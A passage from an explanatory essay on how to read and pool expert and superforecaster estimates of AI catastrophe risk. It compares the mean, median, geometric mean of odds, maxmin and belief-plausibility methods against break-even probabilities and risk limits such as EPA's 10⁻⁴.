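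By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check 38 of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters performed equally well overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that language models scored much higher than both groups had expected on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

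These results make the superforecasters' past record a weaker reason to trust their low estimates. They don't show that the experts are right about extinction, since a test score measures what AI can do and not the risk it poses.

In a questionnaire after the tournament, FRI told participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the economy as profoundly, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Different expectations about the speed of progress therefore explain some of the disagreement, but the experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups made the same assumption.

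The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also tested whether longer discussion would bring estimates closer together. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger. At the start, the "concerned" group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25 per cent, and the "skeptical" group's was 0.1 per cent. After eight weeks of reading and debate, the medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent, so the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170. Because FRI chose participants for their disagreement, the study shows how far apart informed people can remain, but not how common either view is.

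### Why the spreads are hard to read

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. A permanent loss of human control counts as a catastrophe in the AI Impacts survey even if nobody dies, but not in FRI's survey. If AI killed a billion people and humanity then recovered, that would count in FRI's survey but not in the AI Impacts survey.

Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 experts, in which a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. In 2026 FRI asked about an event that killed at least 50 people or did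 $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 per cent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 per cent.

The period covered matters as much as the definition. In 2022, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.0001 per cent by 2030 and 0.38 per cent by 2100. The AI Impacts question has no end date. In September 2026, the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent within the next decade. His estimate is far more pessimistic than the AI Impacts median, although the percentages are similar, because it covers only ten years and leaves out outcomes in which people survive but lose control.

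Small changes in a question's wording can also change the estimates greatly. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2042. When it asked instead when every occupation would be automated, the answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2098. FRI found a larger effect among the general public. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, and one in 30 million when they saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds.

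Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, in response to an open question, only 3 per cent of researchers named a threat to human existence as their greatest worry. This is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can think extinction 10 per cent likely and still worry more about misinformation or surveillance.

Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before the discussion began at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting for specialists in existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent. People who think the danger is negligible are less likely to attend either event or to make a career of studying it.

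AI Impacts avoided this problem by inviting authors from the whole field, but nine in ten did not reply. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give a probability of at least 10 per cent, the share doing so among everyone invited would be about 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent among respondents. Nobody knows which way the missing answers would move the median. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underrate the survey's methods, partly because earlier descriptions of them were too brief. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less.

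The answers are also not independent. Tournament participants saw earlier estimates and then discussed the question in teams. About 42 per cent of the experts, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a major subject. Like the engineers who relied on the same survey of the dam, people who have read the same arguments may share the same errors. The 241 AI language models whose answers gave the 2026 paper its title were trained on overlapping collections of text, so their answers are not independent either.

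A list of best guesses omits each expert's uncertainty about their own estimate. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that, across all questions, about half of the variation in FRI's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast.

### The estimates beside EPA's limit

The last column of the table divides each estimate by EPA's limit of 10⁻⁴, or 0.01 per cent. The surveys do not report these ratios.

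| Group and outcome | Point in the group's answers | Probability | Multiple of 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group after discussion, existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median | 0.12% | 12 |
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction by 2100 | Median | 0.38% | 38 |
| | Upper quartile | 1% | 100 |
| AI experts in 2022, extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | 0.25% | 25 |
| | Median | 3% | 300 |
| | Upper quartile | 12% | 1,200 |
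| Superforecasters in 2026, more than 10% of people killed by 2100 | Median | 2.4% | 240 |
| AI experts in 2026, more than 10% of people killed by 2100 | Median | 5% | 500 |
| AI researchers in 2024, extinction or disempowerment, no date | Median | 10% | 1,000 |

If a government only wanted to know whether the risk by 2100 exceeds 10⁻⁴, the choice of percentile would hardly matter. Apart from two much lower answers, the tournament's AI experts gave probabilities of about one in 1,000 or more, so nearly every percentile of their answers is above the limit. At the wildlife refuge, the whole RME range was also above the limit.

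If the limit were higher, the choice of percentile could determine whether the risk was acceptable. At a limit of 1 per cent, the AI experts' lower quartile would be acceptable but their median would not. The percentile also affects how far a government would have to reduce the risk. To reach 10⁻⁴, it would need a reduction by a factor of 25 if it accepted the experts' lower quartile, or 1,200 if it accepted the upper quartile.

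The choice matters even more over shorter periods. EPA's limit covers a 70-year lifetime, which is close to the period from 2022 to 2100. Spread evenly, the limit allows a risk of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the eight years from 2022 to 2030. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 10⁻⁶, less than a tenth of that, but the AI experts' median was 2 × 10⁻⁴, about 18 times as much. The experts' answers for 2030 differed by roughly ten orders of magnitude, so some percentiles would be below the limit and others far above it.

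All these comparisons are loose, because EPA did not set its limit with losses on the scale of extinction in mind. If each of the 2,000 residents around the timber yard had a cancer risk of 10⁻⁴, the expected number of cancers would be 0.2, and the town would survive whatever happened. A 10⁻⁴ chance of extinction gives each person a 10⁻⁴ risk of death, so the expected number of deaths among eight billion people is 800,000. But the actual number would be either zero or eight billion, and in the second case there would be no later generations.

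Superfund assessors can measure many of their inputs, although they usually extrapolate the slope factor from animal data. Nobody has comparable measurements for extinction risk, and some critics think estimates of it should not guide policy. EPA also compares 10⁻⁴ with a deliberately cautious estimate of risk, whereas a panel's median is the middle of its members' best guesses.

### How few people stand behind a high percentile

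With a small panel, a high percentile depends on one or two people. A common way to find a percentile is to sort the answers from lowest to highest and calculate:

Position = percentile × (number of answers + 1)

This method puts the 95th percentile of 29 answers at position 0.95 × 30 = 28.5, halfway between the second-highest and highest answers. It would put the 99.9th percentile at position 29.97, but there is no 30th answer, so that percentile is undefined. Some software still reports a figure close to the highest answer, which makes the result look more informative than it is.

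As an invented example, suppose the three highest answers are 40, 50 and 95 per cent, and the 95th percentile is 72.5 per cent. If the person who gave the highest answer had not taken part, the 95th percentile would fall to 45.5 per cent. The median would move by at most half the gap between two neighbouring answers in the middle of the list, which is usually a much smaller change.

The table shows how many people would be above each percentile in the panels described earlier.

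| Panel | Answers | Above the 90th | Above the 95th | Above the 99th | Above the 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | 29 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | 1,489 | 149 | 74 | 15 | 1.5 |

Even if FRI had drawn the 29 experts at random from a very large group, there would be a 23 per cent chance (0.95²⁹) that none was above that group's 95th percentile, and a 97 per cent chance that none was above the 99.9th. FRI would need about 3,000 experts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one above the 99.9th.

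A Superfund assessor who has too few values at the top of a simulation can tell the computer to draw more. A survey organiser can recruit more experts, but shared errors limit what they add. Suppose that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. For the purpose of taking an average, *n* such experts are worth:

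Number of independent experts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between experts' errors, *r*, is 0.3, then 29 experts provide about as much information as 3.1 independent ones, and 1,489 provide about as much as 3.3. Nobody has measured *r* for extinction forecasts, and nobody can measure it directly because the errors are unknown.

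## Which percentile of the AI estimates should policy act on?

If a government wants to minimise the expected harm from a single possible catastrophe, it should act on the mean of the experts' estimates rather than a percentile, giving more weight to the experts it trusts more. There are serious arguments for the median, for another kind of average and for figures near the top of the range, and some critics think governments should not act on these estimates at all. For many policies, every candidate figure leads to the same decision.

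### One panel, five numbers

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century, and their answers, in per cent, are 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50. Combining such answers into one number is called pooling, and the result depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.9% |
| Median | 2% |
| Mean | 9.5% |
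| 90th percentile | 47.5% |
| Highest answer | 50% |

The first method uses odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 10 per cent chance, for example, is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying the ten experts' odds and taking the tenth root gives odds of about 0.0087, or a probability of 0.9 per cent.

With only ten answers, this panel has no 95th percentile, for the same reason that the 29 tournament experts had no 99.9th.

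### Why expected harm depends only on the mean

Let *H* be the harm if the catastrophe happens, and let *p₁*, *p₂* and so on be the experts' probabilities. The government gives each expert a weight, *w₁*, *w₂* and so on, according to how likely it thinks that expert is to be right. The weights add up to 1.

1. If the first expert is right, the expected harm is *p₁* × *H*.
2. The government does not know who is right, so it multiplies each expert's figure by that expert's weight and adds the results: *w₁p₁H* + *w₂p₂H* + …
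3. Every term contains *H*, so the total is *H* × (*w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + …).

The expression in brackets is the weighted mean, which is the only feature of the spread that affects the expected harm. If everyone on a panel says 5 per cent, the expected harm is the same as if half say zero and half say 10 per cent.

The same reasoning gives a test for a particular policy. Suppose a measure costs *c*, and would avert harm worth *B* if the catastrophe were otherwise coming. Its expected benefit is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by *B*, so it is worth taking when:

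Probability > *c* ÷ *B*

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. For example, if we value the catastrophe at $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, and each measure in the table would prevent it one time in 100, then *B* is $1 trillion.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Figures that favour the measure |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.2% | All |
| $14 billion | 1.4% | Median, mean, 90th percentile |
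| $50 billion | 5% | Mean, 90th percentile |
| $200 billion | 20% | 90th percentile |
| $600 billion | 60% | None |

Officials need to decide how to pool the estimates only when a measure's break-even probability falls between the candidate figures, as it does in the middle three rows. They can adopt the $2 billion measure and reject the $600 billion one without making that decision.

The value of *B* is also uncertain and can matter more than the pooling method. If the $50 billion measure would prevent the catastrophe only one time in 1,000, its break-even probability rises to 50 per cent, which no figure in the first table exceeds. If the government instead puts the loss from the catastrophe ten times higher, the break-even probability falls to 0.5 per cent, and every figure in the table is high enough to justify the measure.

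### How this fits the percentile rule for water filters

The same logic explains why the water company, which did not know how much of a chemical would arrive, was right to use a percentile. The company is deciding whether to add each kilogram of filter capacity, and the percentile marks the last kilogram worth adding. If each kilogram of shortfall costs 19 times as much as a kilogram of spare capacity, the company should install filters up to the 95th percentile. At that point, the chance that it will need another kilogram of capacity has fallen to 5 per cent, which is the break-even probability.

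If a government is deciding whether to take one measure against one catastrophe, and wrongly doing nothing would be 19 times as bad as wrongly acting, it should act when the probability of the catastrophe is above 5 per cent. That threshold already accounts for the greater harm of wrongly doing nothing. A government that also used the 95th percentile of the estimates instead of the mean would be counting the same reason for caution twice.

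Percentiles become useful again when policymakers have to plan for a quantity, such as the number of emergency generators hospitals would need after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid.

### Outliers and weights

The two highest answers contribute 79 per cent of the panel's mean. If the government gives each of those two experts half as much weight as the others, the mean drops from 9.5 to 6.3 per cent. The formula does not specify the weights. Past accuracy would be a natural basis for them, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between its tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

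*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the mean, but one of its readers gave a counterexample. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent investment.

Another reader replied with a case where the high estimate is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine of them treat the sequence as random and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same as in the lottery case, so no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both. In the lottery case, people can give the tenth person almost no weight because they know how lotteries work.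 Nobody has comparable knowledge of which experts are mistaken about AI catastrophe.

If a government treats human extinction as infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero, and any measure that lowers the risk even slightly is justified, whatever its drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. They point out that even with a finite value, a 1 per cent chance of losing billions of lives could seem to justify drastic steps such as halting AI development. Anyone who uses the mean this way has to count the harm a halt would do, including any chance that it would make a catastrophe more likely.

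### What the average hides

Another objection is that the risk may be close to the mean of 10 per cent in very few of the situations the world could be in. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the case for an AI catastrophe into a series of premises and gives each a probability. By May 2022, Carlsmith's overall estimate of the risk by 2070 was above 10 per cent. When a catastrophe requires several steps, uncertainty about each one can make the distribution of the overall risk very lopsided.

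Suppose there are three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

| Steps with a 90% probability | Chance of this being the true situation | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| Three | 1 in 8 | 73% |

The mean risk is 12.5 per cent, but the mean alone does not show that there is an even chance that the true risk is below 1 per cent and a one in eight chance that it is 73 per cent.

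The mean is still the right figure if the government has to decide once and for all today and the measure would work equally well in all four situations. Either condition may not hold. For example, adopting the $50 billion measure now has an expected net benefit of $75 billion. If research could first show which situation we are in, the government would act only in the two more dangerous ones, and the expected net benefit would rise to about $96 billion. Research that gave a clear answer in time would therefore be worth up to $21 billion.

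The measure may also be least effective where the danger is greatest. If it prevents only one catastrophe in 1,000 in the most dangerous situation, and one in 100 in the others, its expected benefit falls to $43 billion, less than it costs. An official who compared the mean risk of 12.5 per cent with the 5 per cent break-even probability would still have approved it. To avoid this error, the official can calculate the benefit in each situation and then take the average, instead of multiplying an average risk by an average effect.

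The lopsided shape depends on the assumption that the steps are independent. An expert who thinks one step is likely will often think the others are likely too, because the same general view of AI informs all the answers. If the three probabilities in the example are always all high or all low, the risk is equally likely to be 73 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and the mean rises to 36.5 per cent. Analysts who combine one expert's answer on the first step with another's on the second can therefore make the overall risk look much smaller than the experts believe it is.

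### The median

Survey organisers often report medians. *Forecasting AI Progress (2022)*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, fitted a curve to each person's forecasts and used the medians of the curves' parameters, because this method is simpler, is less sensitive to outliers, and has given more accurate forecasts in earlier research. The median and mean methods gave similar dates for the 50 per cent point in the 2019 data. They are much less likely to agree when the answers range from 0.001 to 50 per cent.

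On the tournament questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could check, the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation. It was also slightly more accurate than assuming no change, though no more accurate than extending past trends. This is a good reason to trust a group's median over one member's opinion, but it does not show that the median is better than the mean. Many of the questions were also about unlikely events that did not happen, which favours any method that gives low numbers.

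The median's resistance to outliers is also a weakness in decisions about catastrophe, because the highest estimates can rise sharply without changing it. If the four highest answers on the invented panel rose from 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent to 60, 70, 80 and 90, the median would still be 2 per cent, while the mean would rise from 9.5 to 30.5 per cent. Four of the ten experts would then think catastrophe more likely than not, but a government that used the median would have no reason to change its policy.

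### The geometric mean of the odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of the odds argue that the ordinary mean wastes information in very low estimates. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of an event at 10 per cent, and an insider with better information says 0.1 per cent. The ordinary mean is 5.05 per cent. If the insider says 0.01 per cent instead, the ordinary mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 1.0 to 0.3 per cent.

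The method also has an attractive property called external Bayesianity. When new evidence arrives and all the experts agree on how strong it is, they get the same answer whether they revise their estimates before pooling them or pool them first and then revise the result. With the ordinary mean, the order can matter.

The geometric mean of the odds has also done well in practice. When researchers pooled the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, it was more accurate than the mean or the median. The three methods ranked in the same order in a test on about 850 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, but the gaps were small. The average squared error was 0.116 for the geometric mean of the odds, 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean.

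The main objection to the geometric mean of the odds is that one badly wrong expert can distort it. Suppose two engineers inspect the dam above a town. One says it has a 50 per cent chance of bursting tonight, and the other says one in 10 trillion. The geometric mean of the odds gives about one in three million, which would suggest that it is safe to stay, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 25 per cent. Unless there is a strong reason to dismiss the first engineer, the townspeople should leave.

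Experts sometimes report whatever figure their model produces, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. This weakens the defence that no competent engineer would say one in 10 trillion and that the town should discard such an estimate before pooling. The method also fails if anybody answers zero, as a few participants in the 2022 tournament did, because the pooled probability is then zero whatever the others think. On the invented panel, leaving out the expert who said 0.001 per cent would double the pooled estimate from 0.9 to 1.8 per cent, but would raise the mean only from 9.5 to 10.5 per cent.

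*Average probabilities, not log odds* raises another problem with the geometric mean of odds, which is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100 per cent. Suppose AI must lead to exactly one of three outcomes: extinction, survival without control, or neither. One expert gives them probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 per cent, the second 25, 50 and 25, and the third 25, 25 and 50. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome a probability of 32.5 per cent, so the three add up to less than 100. An analyst can scale them up to a third each, but then the probability of extinction rises only because the survey also asked about the other outcomes. The ordinary mean gives a third each without any adjustment.

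The better method depends on why the experts disagree. The mean is correct if one expert has the right model of the world and the others' answers add nothing, but nobody can tell which expert it is. The geometric mean is more defensible when all the experts have weighed the same evidence carefully and differ over details. Neither works if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 50 per cent, and each finds independent evidence that lowers their estimate to 25. Together their evidence justifies 10 per cent, below both answers. If both had started at 10 per cent and risen to 25, the combined answer would be 50.

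The AI panels look closer to the first case. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a follow-up to the tournament traced much of the disagreement to fundamental differences in worldview. That favours using the mean for decisions. The accuracy tests are only weak evidence against the mean, because they covered ordinary events and not a catastrophe to which forecasters assign perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance.

### A high percentile

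People often prefer known probabilities to unknown ones, which economists call ambiguity aversion. For example, many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball would choose a jar of 50 red and 50 black balls over a jar of 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. They would choose the same jar if the prize were for a black ball. No single estimate of the unknown mixture can explain both choices, because if red is less than 50 per cent likely, black must be more than 50 per cent likely.

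In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a formal rule. The decision-maker considers a set of plausible probabilities rather than a single one, calculates the expected result of each action under each probability, and chooses the action whose worst expected result is least bad. The rule is called maxmin because it maximizes the minimum expected result.

If the set is the panel's ten answers, the worst case for doing nothing is a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that probability, skipping the $50 billion measure would lose $500 billion of expected benefit, so the government acts. In this example, maxmin amounts to using the highest answer. Using a high percentile is a milder version that ignores the few highest answers.

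Some variants give the worst case only part of the weight. One combines the highest and lowest answers. If each gets half the weight, the government acts as though the probability were 25 per cent, and if the highest gets a tenth, the figure is 5 per cent. Another combines the highest answer with the mean, which gives 17.6 per cent if the highest gets a fifth of the weight. These rules are less extreme, but the government has to justify the weight it chooses, which is no easier than justifying a percentile.

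One objection is that these rules hand influence to whoever gives the most extreme answer. If the most worried expert said 99 per cent instead of 50, the 90th percentile of the panel would rise from 47.5 to 91.6 per cent. The mean would rise from 9.5 to 14.4 per cent, and the median would not change. An expert who wanted strict regulation and knew that the government used a high percentile would have a reason to exaggerate the risk.

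To be consistent, a government must also apply the rule to the harms of regulation. Suppose the $50 billion measure might delay new medicines and other benefits worth $2 trillion, and experts put the chance of this anywhere from almost zero to 30 per cent. The worst case for acting is then an expected loss of $600 billion plus the cost of the measure, against $500 billion for doing nothing, so a government that follows maxmin would do nothing. If the average estimate of that chance is only 1 per cent, a government that uses means would add $20 billion to the cost of the measure. This raises the break-even probability to 7 per cent, which is still below the panel's mean of 9.5 per cent, so that government would adopt the measure.

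Supporters of maxmin can accept this, since the rule isn't meant to favour regulation in every case. But it leaves little support for using a high percentile of the catastrophe estimates alone, because that means being cautious about one danger while using average estimates for all the others.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests that ambiguity aversion might often be sensible because someone who knows more may be able to profit from another person's ignorance. In AI policy, a developer may know more than the government about its own system and may gain from a low estimate. This is a reason to give the developer's estimate less weight or to demand the evidence behind it, but not to believe the most alarming outside estimate.

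If a government regards extinction as worse than eight billion separate deaths because there would be no later generations, it can assign a higher value to the harm. This openly lowers the break-even probability without changing the estimate of the risk.

### Acting on none of the estimates

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no method of pooling the estimates can make them reliable. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that all three fail for AI catastrophe.

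A forecaster can base an estimate on past cases, a well-tested theory or their own judgement. Insurers predict car accidents from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles losing control of a superhuman machine. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones and use physics to estimate the damage. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI progress and how governments will respond to it. That leaves judgement, which others may trust if the forecaster has a good record.

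They think a forecaster's track record doesn't help here either. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that he never goes below 1 per cent. The second can overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the two differ only on events with a probability below 1 per cent, and by at most one percentage point, so their overall scores are almost identical. To be 95 per cent confident of telling them apart, an observer would need about 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another. The first rule also penalises underestimates without limit, and anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Forecasters who are unsure therefore have a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

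Narayanan and Kapoor also appeal to political legitimacy. They argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain the numbers behind a burdensome rule. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

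Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the evidence is strong, but their policy conclusion is harder to defend. A government that refuses to use a probability still has to accept or reject the $14 billion measure. If it rejects the measure because the risk seems too small, it is acting as though the probability were below 1.4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgement themselves when they say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied to them that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that policies should help in that case too.

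Requiring a policy to do good even if the risk is negligible would also exclude some cheap precautions. A shelter meant only for a dam burst is no use to a town if the dam is safe, but the town may still be right to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict freedom have to prove their case. That argument is reasonable for a ban on releasing AI models, but less persuasive for a public research programme or an emergency plan, which restricts nobody.

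Carlsmith offers a more modest defence of numbers. He describes his probabilities as unstable and subjective, but thinks they communicate his view better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and make it easier for others to say exactly where they disagree. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk (2023)*, an economic analysis, goes much further and treats the 2022 tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes. Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the quality of the evidence is compatible with Carlsmith's reason for using numbers, but not with treating the forecasts as a gold standard.

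### Belief and plausibility

A different response is to ask experts for more than one number. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He gives the example of a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen.

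| Measure | What it expresses | Value for a star |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | How far the evidence supports a star | 1/6, the one side known to have a star |
| Probability | The best estimate from the sides already seen | 1/3, one star on three sides |
| Plausibility | How far the evidence leaves a star possible | 4/6, every side except the two blanks |

For a catastrophe, Lohn proposes three figures that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it will not (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief is *C*, plausibility is *C* + *I*, and probability is *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*). An expert who says "25 per cent" might mean *C* = 0.25, *N* = 0.75 and *I* = 0. But an expert who knows almost nothing, with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and *I* = 0.996, would give the same probability.

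This could change how officials interpret the gap between the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Lohn shows that probabilities of 25 and 0.1 per cent are compatible with the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The groups would then disagree only about the strength of the evidence against it. He does not claim that the groups actually held the same belief. The worried group drew on cases where more intelligent species had driven others extinct, and the sceptics on a view that sweeping changes are usually slow, so their beliefs probably differed too.

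Lohn also works through ways of combining experts' estimates. Suppose one expert is 15 per cent certain of catastrophe and 85 per cent certain there will be none, the other's figures are 20 and 80 per cent, and neither assigns any weight to not knowing.

1. They agree on catastrophe to the extent of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
2. They agree on no catastrophe to the extent of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
3. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them.

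Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so the combined belief is 0.03 and the plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03 ÷ 0.71 = 0.042. That is far below either expert's figure because the rule treats the experts as independent witnesses who both have evidence against a catastrophe. If the experts have merely read the same papers, Lohn recommends a different method, which reduces to the geometric mean of the odds when neither expert admits ignorance.

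He acknowledges that the rules can give very different and even paradoxical answers, and that experts may be no better at judging belief and plausibility than at judging probability. He recommends only that policymakers keep asking for the probability and also ask, separately, how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe.

Those questions would help officials decide how much weight to give each expert and whether research could settle the matter, but officials would still need a decision rule. For the $50 billion measure, the break-even probability of 5 per cent lies between the belief of 0.03 and the plausibility of 0.32. A government that acts on plausibility is cautious in much the same way as one that uses a high percentile.

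### Limits on AI risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) draws on the practice of other industries to propose explicit risk limits for AI. It notes that AI companies did not seem to use such limits. Companies that had said which systems would be too dangerous to release had defined the danger by what a system could do.

A company can use a risk limit directly, by comparing it with the estimated risk of a new system before release, or indirectly, by using it to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discuss how to define the type and level of risk for a limit. A company also has to decide which estimate to compare with that level. On the invented panel, the geometric mean of the odds, at 0.9 per cent, meets a limit of 1 per cent, but the median and the mean do not.

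Setting limits on capabilities does not avoid the problem. Suppose that two companies will accept a 0.1 per cent chance that a system causes a major disaster, and that both ask the same experts about two kinds of system:

| System | Median estimate | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Can do a day's skilled work unaided | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Can do a week's skilled work unaided | 0.2% | 3% |

A company that uses the median can release the first system but not the second. One that uses the 90th percentile can release neither. If both published the same limit of 0.1 per cent, an outsider who saw only that number would not know that one company's rule was stricter.
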